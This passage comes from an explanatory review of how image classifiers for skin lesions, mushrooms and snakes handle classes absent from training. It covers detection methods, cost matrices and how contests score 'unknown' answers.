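The same 25 algorithms called 47.1% of the untrained images malignant. They labelled 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues think colour is probably responsible for much of this, because basal cell carcinomas are pink and so were most of the untrained lesions. The mistakes differed between kinds of lesion:

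| What the image shows | Called malignant | Most common wrong answer | Recognised as untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scar | 57% | Basal cell carcinoma (44%) | 10% |
| Normal variation in the skin | 53% | Melanoma (31%) | 12% |
| Inflammatory disease | 48% | Basal cell carcinoma (36%) | 10% |
| Benign growth | 39% | Basal cell carcinoma (28%) | 11% |
| Infection | 30% | Benign keratosis (18%) | 14% |

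If doctors had relied on these algorithms, nearly half of the patients with conditions absent from the training data might have had an unnecessary biopsy and worried about cancer. This mistake is harmful, but less dangerous than the reverse, like calling an edible mushroom poisonous.

The more serious mistake would be to tell someone with a rare cancer that the lesion is benign. The challenge provides very little evidence about this risk, because the untrained category was mostly benign and none of its five groups consisted of cancers. The algorithms gave benign names to about 27% of the untrained images, which did little harm because the lesions were benign. We can't assume that a rare cancer would get a benign name at the same rate, since it may look different from a scar or a patch of eczema.

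The top 25 algorithms correctly identified 70% of melanomas but classified about 19% as benign, usually as moles, even though they had trained on melanomas. They could well do worse on a cancer missing from the training images.

### Training on rare conditions

In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google (2021) tested transfer more directly. They used 14,427 cases from clinics in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs taken with ordinary digital cameras. The known classes were the 26 most common conditions, with at least 100 cases each, and the outsiders were the other 199. Each outsider condition was rare, and some had only one case, but together they make up about a fifth of the cases at such clinics.

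Each rare condition went into only one of three groups: 68 were used for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test. To do well on the test, a network therefore had to recognise that conditions it had never encountered were unfamiliar.

Because 68 rare conditions have too little in common to fit well in one extra class, Guha Roy and colleagues gave each its own class and added a term that groups them together. They call the result the hierarchical outlier detection loss:

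$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(g \mid x)$$

Here $y$ is the exact condition and $g$ is its group, either "common" or "rare". The probability of the rare group is the sum over the training outsiders:

$$p(\text{rare} \mid x) = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{training outsiders}} p(c \mid x)$$

The first term rewards the network for identifying the exact condition, and the second rewards it for identifying the right group. Suppose a training photograph shows a rare condition, and the network gives 20% to that condition, 30% to other rare ones and 50% to common ones. If it moves 20 percentage points from the common conditions to the wrong rare ones, the first term stays the same but the second falls from 0.69 to 0.36. With the second term weighted by $\lambda = 0.1$, the value chosen in the paper, the total loss falls only from 1.68 to 1.65.

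After training, the system refuses a photograph if the rare group's total probability is too high. Suppose a patient has a rare condition that was missing from the training set, and the network gives 30% to eczema, 20% to other common conditions and 2.5% to each of 20 rare ones. Eczema is the most likely single answer, but the rare conditions add up to 50%, so a system with a 40% threshold refuses the photograph.

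The table shows results on the 65 test conditions for a network that had first learned from a very large collection of everyday photographs.

| Treatment of training outsiders | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None used, softmax score | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One extra class | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 extra classes | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| 68 extra classes and the group term, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 0.794 | 74.0% |
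| 68 extra classes and the group term, $\lambda$ = 1 | 0.713 | 50.5% |

Training on some rare conditions helped with others. The network misranked about 28% of pairs without outsiders in its training data and about 21% with the full method. It also became more accurate on the common conditions.

Most of the improvement over a single extra class came from naming the rare conditions separately. The group term added only 0.011, about as much as the variation between training runs, and a large weight on it ruined the classifier. Naming the conditions separately requires a diagnosis for every training outsider. A clinic may well have these diagnoses, but a developer who gathers stray images from the web usually won't. Outlier exposure, which had worked well on everyday photographs, made almost no difference here.

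The method also raised AUROC by 0.020 to 0.023 with each of three other kinds of initial training, but accuracy on common conditions fell by 2.3 to 5.3 points compared with using a single extra class. Guha Roy and colleagues suggest this may be because they kept the version of each network that best detected outsiders, which was not always the best at naming known conditions.

AUROC improved as more rare conditions were included in training, from 0.731 with 17 conditions to 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. The number of cases also rose, from 230 to 1,111, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the variety of conditions and how much from the number of cases. Guha Roy and colleagues see no plateau and expect further gains from more outsiders. But the last 17 conditions added only 0.007, less than the variation between runs.

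Averaging five networks trained with the hierarchical loss also raised AUROC, from 0.794 to 0.816. The researchers then searched through 40 networks for the five that worked best together on the validation conditions. Three of the chosen networks had started from everyday photographs, and two had gone on to learn from unlabelled skin images. The five together reached an AUROC of 0.830, with 76.3% accuracy on common conditions. The comparison didn't include an ensemble of networks trained only on common conditions, so some of the gain might have been possible without training on outsiders.

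Even this system would make many mistakes. When the threshold limited one kind of error to 5%, the other kind occurred 61% of the time.

### How far the result carries over

Guha Roy and colleagues note that their test may be too pessimistic, since some outsiders in real use will be conditions the system was trained on. The test may also be too optimistic, because the rare conditions in training and in the test came from the same clinics, and the researchers balanced the groups for medical risk and skin type. The study therefore shows transfer to new diseases among similar patients and cameras, while the winning ISIC team had to rely on outside images that differed from the test in many ways.

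The two results are also hard to compare because AUROC measures only ranking, while ISIC counted how often an algorithm output the label "not trained". An algorithm that ranks well but has a badly placed threshold might almost never predict that label.

The Google study also has some evidence on dangerous outsiders. Dermatologists sorted the test conditions by the worst outcome if untreated, with the high-risk group covering permanent impairment, life-threatening injury and death. The mixed ensemble had an AUROC of 0.892 on the 64 high-risk cases, compared with 0.814 on medium-risk and 0.833 on low-risk ones. An ensemble of five simpler networks with one extra class scored 0.816 on the high-risk cases.

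The most dangerous group was the easiest to detect, which is encouraging, but it had only 64 cases, so sampling error alone could move the figure by about five percentage points. The group also includes conditions such as hives, which are rarely fatal. The results don't show how many high-risk cases the system would have called harmless, so they don't fill the gap the ISIC study left on missed cancers.

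### What the mistakes cost

Guha Roy and colleagues also compared systems with a cost matrix, which a dermatologist checked:

| True condition | Correct name | Wrong name | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rare | – | 1 | 0 |

A wrong name can make patients lose trust in the system. Refusing to name a common condition carries half the penalty of a wrong name, because the patient can still go to a doctor. On this measure, the mixed ensemble did better than the ensemble of basic networks, whatever share of outsiders the two refused. The mixed ensemble's penalty was lowest at a threshold that refused 92% of outsiders.

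That threshold depends heavily on the share of outsiders. The test had 1,192 common cases and 937 rare ones, so 44% were outsiders, about twice the share in the original data. If the mixed ensemble had named every case, its total penalty would have been about 1,220, compared with only 596 for refusing every case. If outsiders made up 20% of cases, the penalty for naming everything would be about 580, slightly less than for refusing everything. A clinic with a smaller share of rare cases than the test should therefore refuse less often.

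The costs also leave out medical severity. Mistaking a life-threatening disease for a harmless one costs 1, the same as confusing eczema with acne. Suppose instead that giving a common name to a high-risk outsider costs 100, the figure used earlier for eating a poisonous mushroom. Making that mistake in six of the 64 high-risk cases would then cost more than refusing to classify any of the test patients. The researchers describe their numbers as rough approximations. The matrix is a reasonable way to compare two systems, but a developer should not use it to set the threshold for a real system.

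### When the test outsiders are easy

Some studies report far better results on skin images than the Google team did, largely because they test with easier outsiders. Zaid, Ali and colleagues (2021) show how much this matters in *Out of distribution detection for skin and malaria images* by testing one method on both easier and harder outsiders.

Their method trains on artificial outsiders instead of real ones. It makes them by finding the part of each training image that most influences the classifier, usually the lesion, and covering it with healthy skin from the same image. The network learns to separate the features of these altered images from those of real lesions, and to group lesions of the same class together. The system then judges a new image by its distance from the most similar training images. It adds to that distance if the new image would not be among those training images'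 own closest neighbours.

They first trained on all eight ISIC categories and tested with images from elsewhere. Then they withheld one category at a time and used it as the outsider. The last column gives the share of outsiders accepted at a threshold that kept 95% of known lesions.

| Test outsiders | AUROC | Outsiders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 0.999 | 1% |
| Healthy skin through a dermatoscope | 0.987 | 4% |
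| Everyday photographs | 0.972 | 9% |
| Basal cell carcinoma, withheld | 0.742 | 64% |
| Moles, withheld | 0.701 | 93% |
| Melanoma, withheld | 0.663 | 88% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma, withheld | 0.618 | 83% |

The average AUROC was 0.984 over six sets of easy outsiders but only 0.662 over the eight withheld categories, so the first three rows alone would make the problem look almost solved. Zaid and colleagues acknowledge that detecting the withheld categories is extremely difficult because those lesions look so much like the known ones.

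The altered training images probably explain much of the difference. Training on them teaches the network to reject skin without a visible lesion, and several of the easy test sets contain such images, either healthy skin or lesions hidden behind a black box. This is of little use for melanoma, where there is a lesion to see. We also can't tell whether the method helped with withheld diseases, since that test didn't include a plain classifier for comparison. The method clearly helped on the easy outsiders, where plain softmax averaged only 0.682.

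The melanoma row is also the closest measure in these studies of the more serious mistake. A system trained without melanomas accepted 88% of them as belonging to one of its known classes. Some would have been labeled as another cancer, which would still have sent the patient to a doctor. But the known classes also included moles and benign keratosis, and algorithms in the ISIC challenge, where melanoma was a known class, usually gave misclassified melanomas one of those two labels.

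Guha Roy and colleagues had already criticised earlier skin research for concentrating on poor-quality photographs and images of things other than skin. The useful test for dangerous lookalikes is to withhold some diseases from training.

### Newer medical benchmarks

Research since then has not closed the gap. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method that generates artificial outsiders for training. On Skin40, a collection of skin disease photographs, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.703 without its main components. Adding only the outsider loss lowered it to 0.658. On tissue images from the NCT-CRC collection, the full method reached 0.910.

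*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison of 24 scores on 14 sets of medical images. The known classes were cells in tumour samples, instruments in gallbladder surgery, and brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The benchmark has no skin images, and it doesn't test training on outsiders, because all 24 scores work on a classifier that has already been trained. It does test the simpler alternative of a good classifier with a threshold.

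On near outsiders, maximum softmax had an average AUROC of 0.532 and energy 0.488, both close to guessing. ViM, which also uses the network's features, reached 0.807. Confidence was sometimes higher for outsiders than for known inputs. When the surgical classifier predicted "grasper", a tool for holding tissue, its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from robotic operations, which it had not trained on. A confidence threshold would therefore have tended to reject more of the familiar images than the outsiders.

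The highest average, 0.961, came from a method that measures Mahalanobis distance at many layers of the network, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may mislead. Early layers respond to edges and colours, so the method can detect a change of scanner or stain without learning anything about disease. It separated tumour cells almost perfectly when they came from another species, scanner and institution, but did much worse on a different human tumour photographed with the same scanner at the same institution.

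The Google result is more convincing in this respect because its images of common and rare skin conditions came from the same group of clinics, so the network had less chance to succeed by recognising a different camera. A hospital testing its own system should also take images of known and unknown diseases from the same source, then repeat the test with images from elsewhere.

The label "far" can also be misleading. On the surgical images, ViM scored 0.811 on near outsiders but only 0.553 on far ones, which included pictures of bowel polyps. The classifier often labeled the polyp pictures "no instrument" with high confidence, which was arguably correct even though they counted as outsiders in the benchmark.

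### Leaving out the unknown images

Researchers still use the ISIC 2019 test images, but some first remove those from categories absent from the training data. Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik (November 2026), in *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, tested their system on 6,191 of the 8,238 images. They excluded the other 2,047, about a quarter, because they had designed the system for the eight known categories. Their comparison table includes another recent system whose developers also tested it on 6,191 images.

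Alptekin and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 65.0%, against 63.6% for the 2019 winner, but caution that the tests differed. The difference between the tests is large enough to reverse the comparison, since the winner averaged about 71% on the eight known categories and was probably still ahead on those.

Their system's probabilities were well calibrated, with confidence and accuracy differing by about two percentage points on average, but they measured this only on images from the eight categories.

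Other studies do keep the unknown images. Ma, Han and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, trained a network on the eight categories and labelled an image "unknown" whenever the network's highest softmax probability was below 0.6. This classified 70.2% of all 8,238 images correctly. Their balanced accuracy of 75.4% is not comparable with the winner's 63.6%, because it averages, for each category, the share of its images that the system recognises and the share of other images that it correctly excludes. A system that never used the "unknown" label would score 50% for the unknown category on their measure and 0% in the challenge.

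Ma and colleagues give no separate result for the unknown images, but the overall accuracy, which amounts to about 5,786 correct answers, allows a rough estimate. If their system named 76% of the known lesions correctly, as Alptekin and colleagues' system did, it recognised about 54% of the unknown ones, far more than the 2019 algorithms did and more than the dermatologists did. But this estimate depends entirely on the assumed 76%. If the system named 90% of the known lesions correctly, it recognised only about 10% of the unknown ones.

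## Is "unknown" a safe answer? Evidence from mushrooms and snakes

The skin cancer challenge treated failing to recognize a case from outside the known classes like any other wrong answer, however harmful the mistake was. Competitions for identifying mushrooms and snakes penalize dangerous mistakes more heavily, and the mushroom ones also test whether a classifier can answer "unknown". They belong to LifeCLEF, a yearly series of species-identification contests that added unknown species to its plant task in 2016. Its mushroom contest, FungiCLEF, has included unknown species since it began in 2022.

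### Few teams refused anything in 2022

*Overview of FungiCLEF 2022* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2022) describes the first contest. Teams trained on 295,938 photographs of 1,604 species from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a website where volunteers record their finds and experts check the names. The test had 59,420 specimens, most with details such as habitat and date. About 30% belonged to species missing from the training set, and the right answer for these was "unknown".

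Most teams recognised fewer than 5% of the unknown specimens, and 18 of the 30 teams in the published comparison recognised none. One team recognised 45% of them but came last at naming the known species.

The scoring explains much of this. The ranking averaged a score over the 1,165 known species in the test, so recognising an unknown specimen helped only indirectly, by avoiding a false identification as a known species. A team that recognised 16% of the unknown specimens came fourth, even though it classified 67.1% of all specimens correctly, compared with 65.7% for the winner.

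The winner also misclassified 6.63% of the poisonous specimens as edible, but only 0.67% of the edible ones as poisonous. One likely reason is that poisonous mushrooms are rare in the data. *Say No to the Poisonous Fungi* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts 49 poisonous species among the 1,604, accounting for about 4% of the training photographs. If training weights all errors equally, avoiding errors on so few photographs does little to reduce a network's total error.

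### Two sets of costs in 2023

The next contest assigned penalties to these mistakes. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) defines one set of penalties for people who might eat the mushroom. The penalty is 100 for calling a poisonous specimen edible and 1 for calling an edible one poisonous. The other set is for biologists who want to find new species. The penalty is 10 for giving an unknown species a known name, 1 for confusing two known species, and 0.1 for calling a known species "unknown".

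The biologists' costs strongly favour answering "unknown". Suppose an app gives a 98% chance that a mushroom is a chanterelle and a 2% chance that it is an unknown species. Answering "chanterelle" has an expected cost of 0.2 and answering "unknown" about 0.1, so the app should answer "unknown". If 30% of specimens are unknown, as in that year's public test set, a system that always answered "unknown" would have an average cost of only 0.07, compared with the winner's 1.9. A good score on this measure therefore doesn't show that a system can identify any species.

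On the poison measure, the figures in the overview show that the four finalists called between 5.3% and 15.5% of poisonous specimens edible, and about 2% to 2.6% of edible ones poisonous. One passage of the text swaps the two, saying that the dangerous error was rare and the harmless one relatively common. The published costs show that the figures are right. If 2.5% of the specimens were poisonous, the winner's error rates of 5.31% and 2.05% would give an average cost of

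$$100 \times 0.0531 \times 0.025 + 1 \times 0.0205 \times 0.975 = 0.153$$

This matches the cost reported in the overview. Assuming almost exactly the same share of poisonous specimens also reproduces the other three teams' costs. If the error rates are swapped, no single share fits all four.

The winning team also found that refusing to name a species could make the poison score worse. In *Entropy-guided Open-set Fine-grained Fungi Recognition*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained their network with outlier exposure, then answered "unknown" for any specimen whose probabilities were widely spread (high entropy). Compared with a threshold on the maximum logit, this lowered the share of wrong answers from 33.8% to 21.0% but raised the average poison score from 0.190 to 0.254. They explain that the poison score concerns known species, and the entropy rule labelled more of these "unknown".

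### When "unknown" counts as "edible"

The same conflict arose in the 2024 contest, which ranked teams by the sum of two losses (Picek, Šulc and Matas, 2024, *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*). The classification loss was the share of wrong answers, with "unknown" as the right answer for every specimen outside the known classes. The poison loss was the average penalty per specimen, again with 100 for calling a poisonous mushroom edible and 1 for calling an edible one poisonous.

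The official definition doesn't specify whether the answer "unknown" counts as edible or poisonous. Two entrants report that it counted as edible: Etheredge (2024), in *OpenWGAN-GP for Fine-Grained Open-Set Fungi Classification*, and Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer (2024), in *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*. On that reading, each answer adds the following to the total:

| The specimen | Correct name | Wrong edible name | Wrong poisonous name | "Unknown" |
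|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible, on the list | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Poisonous, on the list | 0 | 101 | 1 | 101 |
| Not on the list | – | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose an app's best guess is a death cap, but it gives only a 10% chance of that and a 90% chance that the mushroom is not on the list. Answering "unknown" has an expected cost of 101 × 0.1, or 10.1. Answering "death cap" costs 2 × 0.9, or 1.8. The app does better by giving a name that is probably wrong. If $p$ is the chance of a death cap and the mushroom is otherwise an outsider, refusing is cheaper only when

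$$101p < 2(1-p)$$

So $p$ must be below about 2%. The score counts a refusal as permission to eat, but for a forager, both answers are reasons not to eat the mushroom.

The table puts all outsiders in one row, whether or not they are poisonous. Ren and colleagues report that the 2023 scoring pooled every species missing from the training set under one "unknown" label, and the 2024 contest kept the same cost definitions. The 2023 results also suggest that this label counted as edible. The calculation above works only if about 97.5% of the specimens were in the edible group, which must then include nearly all the outsiders.

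Suppose the jack-o'-lantern is missing from the training set and a system calls one a chanterelle. The mistake would then add nothing to the poison loss. It would cost 1 in total, the same as confusing two edible boletes, while answering "death cap" would cost 2. The official definition does not cover the case, so this is an inference from the participants' descriptions and the published costs. If it is right, the poison loss measures only how well a system handles poisonous species in the training set, not poisonous lookalikes outside it.

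Etheredge criticises the assumption that unknown species are edible, because people keep discovering new poisonous ones. He suggests scoring them as potentially poisonous. If the score counted both outsiders and the answer "unknown" as poisonous, the penalty would be 101 for calling an outsider edible and only 1 for answering "unknown" for a listed poisonous species. A system should then answer "unknown" even for a mushroom that looked edible if the chance that it was an outsider was above about 2%.

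That would fix the conflict, but it would also give a penalty of 101 for labelling a harmless species outside the known classes as an edible one. Experts had identified the species of the unknown specimens, so the organisers could instead look up which ones were poisonous and set a separate penalty for refusing to answer. Calling a poisonous species edible would then carry the same penalty whether or not the species was in the known classes, and the penalty for refusing would represent a forager's lost meal.

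FungiTastic, which compared a fatal poisoning with an empty basket, also includes a test with unknown species. For future contests, Picek and colleagues propose more work on species with few training photographs. That could add more rare species to the known classes, but it doesn't settle how to score an answer of "unknown".

### A penalty described in reverse

Both entrants' papers also reverse the 100-fold penalty in one passage, saying it applies to calling an edible mushroom poisonous. The official definition applies it to calling a poisonous mushroom edible. For Wolf and colleagues, this appears to be only a wording error, because their method guards against calling poisonous mushrooms edible.

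The slip matters more in Etheredge's paper, because the formula for his training loss follows the reversed description:

$$L = -\left[y \log P_{\text{poisonous}} + 100\,(1-y)\log P_{\text{edible}}\right]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a poisonous specimen and 0 for an edible one. If a photograph is equally likely to show either, this loss is lowest when the network gives poison a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. If the 100 were on the first term instead, the best output would be about 99%. A developer who copied the printed formula would train the network to be less cautious about poison.

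His results don't show that effect. Adding the term lowered the poison loss from 0.418 to 0.307 and slightly reduced the share of wrong answers. The program may have used the correct weights, or teaching the network to separate the two groups may have helped even with the wrong weights.

### A detector trained on outsiders

Etheredge's entry had the lowest classification loss in the 2024 contest. It used a small detector that took a classifier's features as input and learned from both real and generated examples from outside the known classes, as OpenGAN does. Ordinary OpenGAN training failed on the mushrooms, apparently because the detector classified every specimen as known.

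Etheredge replaced that training objective with WGAN-GP and named the result OpenWGAN-GP. In a WGAN, the discriminator gives each example a score with no fixed limits, and training widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated examples. A gradient penalty (the "GP") penalizes scores that change too steeply as the features change, which makes training more stable. He also had the generator imitate outsiders instead of known species, because he expected outsiders to be more varied. With one classifier, 41.4% of answers were wrong using OpenGAN and 31.1% using OpenWGAN-GP.

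He then tested refusal with three classifiers whose outputs he averaged:

| Refusal method | Classification loss | Poison loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.379 | 0.181 | 0.560 |
| Softmax threshold | 0.365 | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Outsider detector | 0.229 | 0.444 | 0.673 |
| Outsider detector, ignored when the top guess is poisonous | 0.246 | 0.176 | 0.421 |

Per 1,000 specimens, the detector gave about 150 more correct answers than never refusing, while the softmax threshold gave about 14 more. This strongly supports training on outsiders when suitable photographs exist. Yet the detector's total was worse than never refusing, because its poison loss rose by 0.263, or 263 points per 1,000 specimens. At 100 points each, about three more poisonous specimens per 1,000 labeled "unknown" would account for the increase. If the app had refused to name those mushrooms, nobody would have had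 a reason to eat them.

In the last row, Etheredge ignored the detector whenever the classifier's best guess was a poisonous species. This lost about 17 correct answers per 1,000 specimens, but the poison loss returned to its original level. The rule makes sense outside the contest too. "Poisonous" is at least as clear a warning as "unknown", and if someone has already eaten the mushroom, a correct name could help a doctor. But some specimens from outside the known classes are wrongly given the name of a poisonous species, which could mislead the doctor.

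Etheredge also varied how many photographs of outsiders the detector learned from. These results are for a single classifier:

| Photographs of outsiders | Ignored when the top guess is poisonous | Classification loss | Poison loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.386 | 0.204 |
| 2,000 | No | 0.372 | 0.254 |
| 19,000 | No | 0.279 | 0.592 |
| 19,000 | Yes | 0.295 | 0.204 |
| The same 19,000, three times each | Yes | 0.281 | 0.204 |

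With 2,000 photographs, the detector barely helped. With 19,000, it corrected far more answers, but the poison loss was almost three times as high as with no detector. Better recognition of outsiders therefore made the system look more dangerous. The last row repeats the same outsider photographs with different random distortions, which brings their number close to the 60,000 photographs of known species used in that run.

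The poison loss is the same in the first row and the last two. Because the rule exempts poisonous guesses, the detector can only change edible names to "unknown", and the score treats an edible name and "unknown" alike. The identical figures therefore fit the entrants' description of the rule.

The table doesn't show whether the gain came from more photographs or from a wider range of species. It also doesn't show how well the detector would handle species it had never seen. Most of the test photographs came from the same Danish atlas as the outsiders used in training, so the two sets could share many unknown species. The Google skin study is better evidence of how a detector handles unseen classes, because it kept its training and test outsiders separate.

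### Calling more mushrooms poisonous

The winners of the 2024 contest reduced the poison loss by making their system quicker to name a poisonous species. Wolf and colleagues call the method poisonous reranking. It compares the most likely species with the most likely poisonous one, and names the poisonous one if

$$P_{\text{best poisonous}} > \frac{P_{\text{best overall}}}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 10, a mushroom with a 60% chance of being a chanterelle and a 7% chance of being a death cap gets the name "death cap", because 7% is more than a tenth of 60%. They tested several values on the validation set:

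| $\alpha$ | Classification loss | Poison loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 0.410 | 0.181 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.144 | 0.555 |
| 5 | 0.413 | 0.106 | 0.518 |
| 10 | 0.416 | 0.076 | 0.492 |
| 20 | 0.421 | 0.079 | 0.500 |

At a setting of 10, reranking cut the poison loss by more than half but added six wrong answers per 1,000 specimens. Raising the setting to 20 made both losses worse. Each additional poisonous specimen that the stricter setting caught lowered the poison loss by 100 points, and each edible one that it relabeled raised the loss by 1. Since the poison loss rose overall, fewer than one in 100 of the additional mushrooms it flagged counted as poisonous.

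Reranking is a simplified version of choosing the answer with the least expected harm, and it misses some dangerous cases because it uses the probability of only one poisonous species. If an app gives chanterelle a 50% probability and five poisonous species 2% each, none of the five reaches the required 5%, so the app answers "chanterelle" even though the combined chance of poison is 10%.

Tan and colleagues, who came third, avoided this by merging the 49 poisonous species into one class. Their system classified a mushroom as poisonous if that class had a probability above 1%, then used a second network to choose the species. The expected-cost rule gives almost the same threshold, 1/101, for costs of 100 and 1. Including the costs in training lowered their poison loss from 0.483 to 0.287, and later lowering the threshold from 20% to 1% cut it from 0.258 to 0.123.

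They had the same problem with refusal as the other teams. Refusing high-entropy specimens reduced their classification loss from 0.431 to 0.365 but raised their poison loss from 0.323 to 0.483.

Wolf and colleagues addressed this with two entropy thresholds. The final system changed an edible prediction to "unknown" at an entropy of 2.5, but changed a poisonous one only at 7. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, these values correspond to even splits among about 12 and about 1,100 species. The system therefore withheld a poisonous name only when it was extremely uncertain about the species.

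On the validation set, using two thresholds to decide when to answer "unknown" lowered the classification loss from 0.412 to 0.376 and the poison loss from 0.082 to 0.074. The poison loss can fall because labeling an edible specimen, or one from outside the known classes, as a poisonous species adds a one-point penalty, which answering "unknown" avoids.

A developer concerned with safety might still want a lower threshold for edible names. The contest gave a penalty of only 1 for assigning an edible name to a species outside the known classes, so the teams had little reason to be strict about this error. Neither reranking nor Tan's threshold helps when a model assigns a jack-o'-lantern mushroom a 99% probability of being a chanterelle and almost no probability of being any poisonous species.

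### How much the 2024 ranking proves

The final results on the private test set, which the organisers withheld until the end, were close:

| Team | Classification loss | Poison loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 0.311 | 0.090 | 0.401 |
| Etheredge | 0.244 | 0.163 | 0.407 |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.390 | 0.072 | 0.462 |

The official overview lists the winner's total as 0.362, but that matches its score on the public test set. The two private losses add up to 0.401, as Wolf and colleagues report.

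The private set held a fifth of the 22,412 test specimens, or about 4,480. A poison loss of 0.090 is therefore about 400 points, enough for at most four poisonous specimens called edible. Etheredge's system could have made at most seven such mistakes and Tan's at most three. First and second place were about 25 points apart, a quarter of the penalty for one such mistake, so the winners would have lost first place if they had made one more.

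The larger differences in method are more reliable. Wolf and colleagues measured the effect of reranking on a much larger validation set, and three teams, using different networks, found that refusal raised the poison loss. The ranking also depends on adding the two losses with equal weight. Etheredge's system gave far more correct answers, including refusals of outsiders, while Wolf's and Tan's were better at recognising listed poisonous species. The published scores don't show how many poisonous lookalikes each system called edible, which a developer worried about them would want to know.

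### Snakes and the imaginary antivenom

The snake contests also charge more for dangerous mistakes, but they have no "unknown" answer. Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023*, give these costs:

| True species | Correct name | Wrong harmless name | Wrong venomous name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Venomous | 0 | 5 | 2 |

These numbers rest on the deliberately unrealistic assumption that a single antivenom works for every venomous bite and does no serious harm to a healthy person. Sieber and Železný (2024), in *Do Not Lose to Losses for SnakeCLEF2024*, also describe it as free and always accessible. Picek and colleagues point out that there are in fact hundreds of antivenoms, each effective against only some species, and that unnecessary treatment can cause severe allergic reactions or death. They call the penalties for errors illustrative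 and don't claim that these reflect real risks.

The penalties are also much milder than those for mushrooms. Suppose a photograph has an 80% chance of showing a harmless wolfsnake and a 20% chance of showing a krait, a venomous lookalike. Answering "wolfsnake" has an expected penalty of 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, and answering "krait" has an expected penalty of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so "wolfsnake" is the best answer. With only these two possibilities, "krait" becomes the best answer only when its probability is above 2/7, or about 29%. Under the combined mushroom score, the poisonous name would become the best answer at about 2%.

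The contest's descriptions of its penalties are inconsistent. ImageCLEF's *SnakeCLEF 2023*, the official task page, says that calling a harmless snake venomous carries no penalty, but its table lists a penalty of 2 for that error. The conclusion of the 2023 overview says the same error is penalised most heavily, but the table lists the highest penalty, 5, for calling a venomous snake harmless.

Picek, Hrúz and Durso (2024), in *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024*, kept the same costs and training data. The contests differed in other ways:

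| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regions in the final test | India and Central America | The same, plus southern Africa |
| Location supplied with test photographs | Yes | No |
| Winning method | When unsure, name a venomous species if one is in the top five | Train separate branches for venomous and harmless snakes |
| Winner's total cost, India | 648 | 1,844 |
| Winner's total cost, Central America | 260 | 325 |
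| "Unknown" answer | No | No |

The 2023 winners did worse than the runners-up at naming species, with an average F1 score of 53.6% against 61.4%. They won because they made fewer serious mistakes. The organisers hypothesise that the top-five rule was the reason.

*Multibranch Co-training to Mine Venomous Feature Representation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 winner. During training, one branch of the network learned to name all species, a second concentrated on venomous ones and a third on harmless ones. The first branch also produced a number that set how much weight the other two received, so it had to learn features that indicate whether a snake is venomous. Only this first branch classified the test photographs. On a scale where 100 is perfect and dangerous mistakes count most, the best single network scored 84.5 with this training and 81.1 without it. The two runs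 also varied the test photographs differently, which may explain part of the gap.

The much higher error penalty for India in 2024 doesn't mean that this method is worse. Picek and colleagues attribute the decline in performance mainly to stricter limits on computing power, which none of the 2023 systems would have met. The missing locations probably mattered too, since knowing where a snake was found rules out most of the world's species.

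Sieber and Železný's results don't support another of Picek and colleagues' conclusions, that a training loss based on the costs always helps. They trained one small network with several losses. On the private test set, the standard loss gave a total cost of 5,067. Two losses that used the venom costs lowered this to 4,860 and 4,901, but a third raised it to 5,472. A loss that used no information about venom and only gave rare species more weight reached 4,921. The way a developer puts the costs into training evidently matters, as it did in the chest X-ray study.

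Neither snake contest reported how systems handled venomous species missing from training. This is a large gap for India, where Picek and colleagues estimate that snakebites kill 40,000 to 60,000 people a year. The 2023 data included only 43 of the country's more than 75 medically important venomous species. An app trained on those data would have to misidentify each of the other 30 or more as a species on its list.

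The top-five rule might catch some of these. A krait missing from the list would probably resemble the listed kraits, so one of those could well be among the top five predictions, and the app would return "venomous". The rule would be less useful for a venomous snake that looked like several harmless species and no listed venomous one. It also applies only when the classifier's confidence is low.

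A forager can throw away an unidentified mushroom, but a patient with an unidentified snakebite still needs a decision about treatment. With the imaginary antivenom, a clinic could treat every patient whose snake was classified as "unknown", and the worst result would be a wasted dose. With real antivenoms, the clinic would still have to decide whether to treat the patient and which product to use. A wrong name could lead it to the wrong antivenom, so "unknown" can still be the better answer, but the risk of giving that answer depends on what else the clinic can use to identify the snake.
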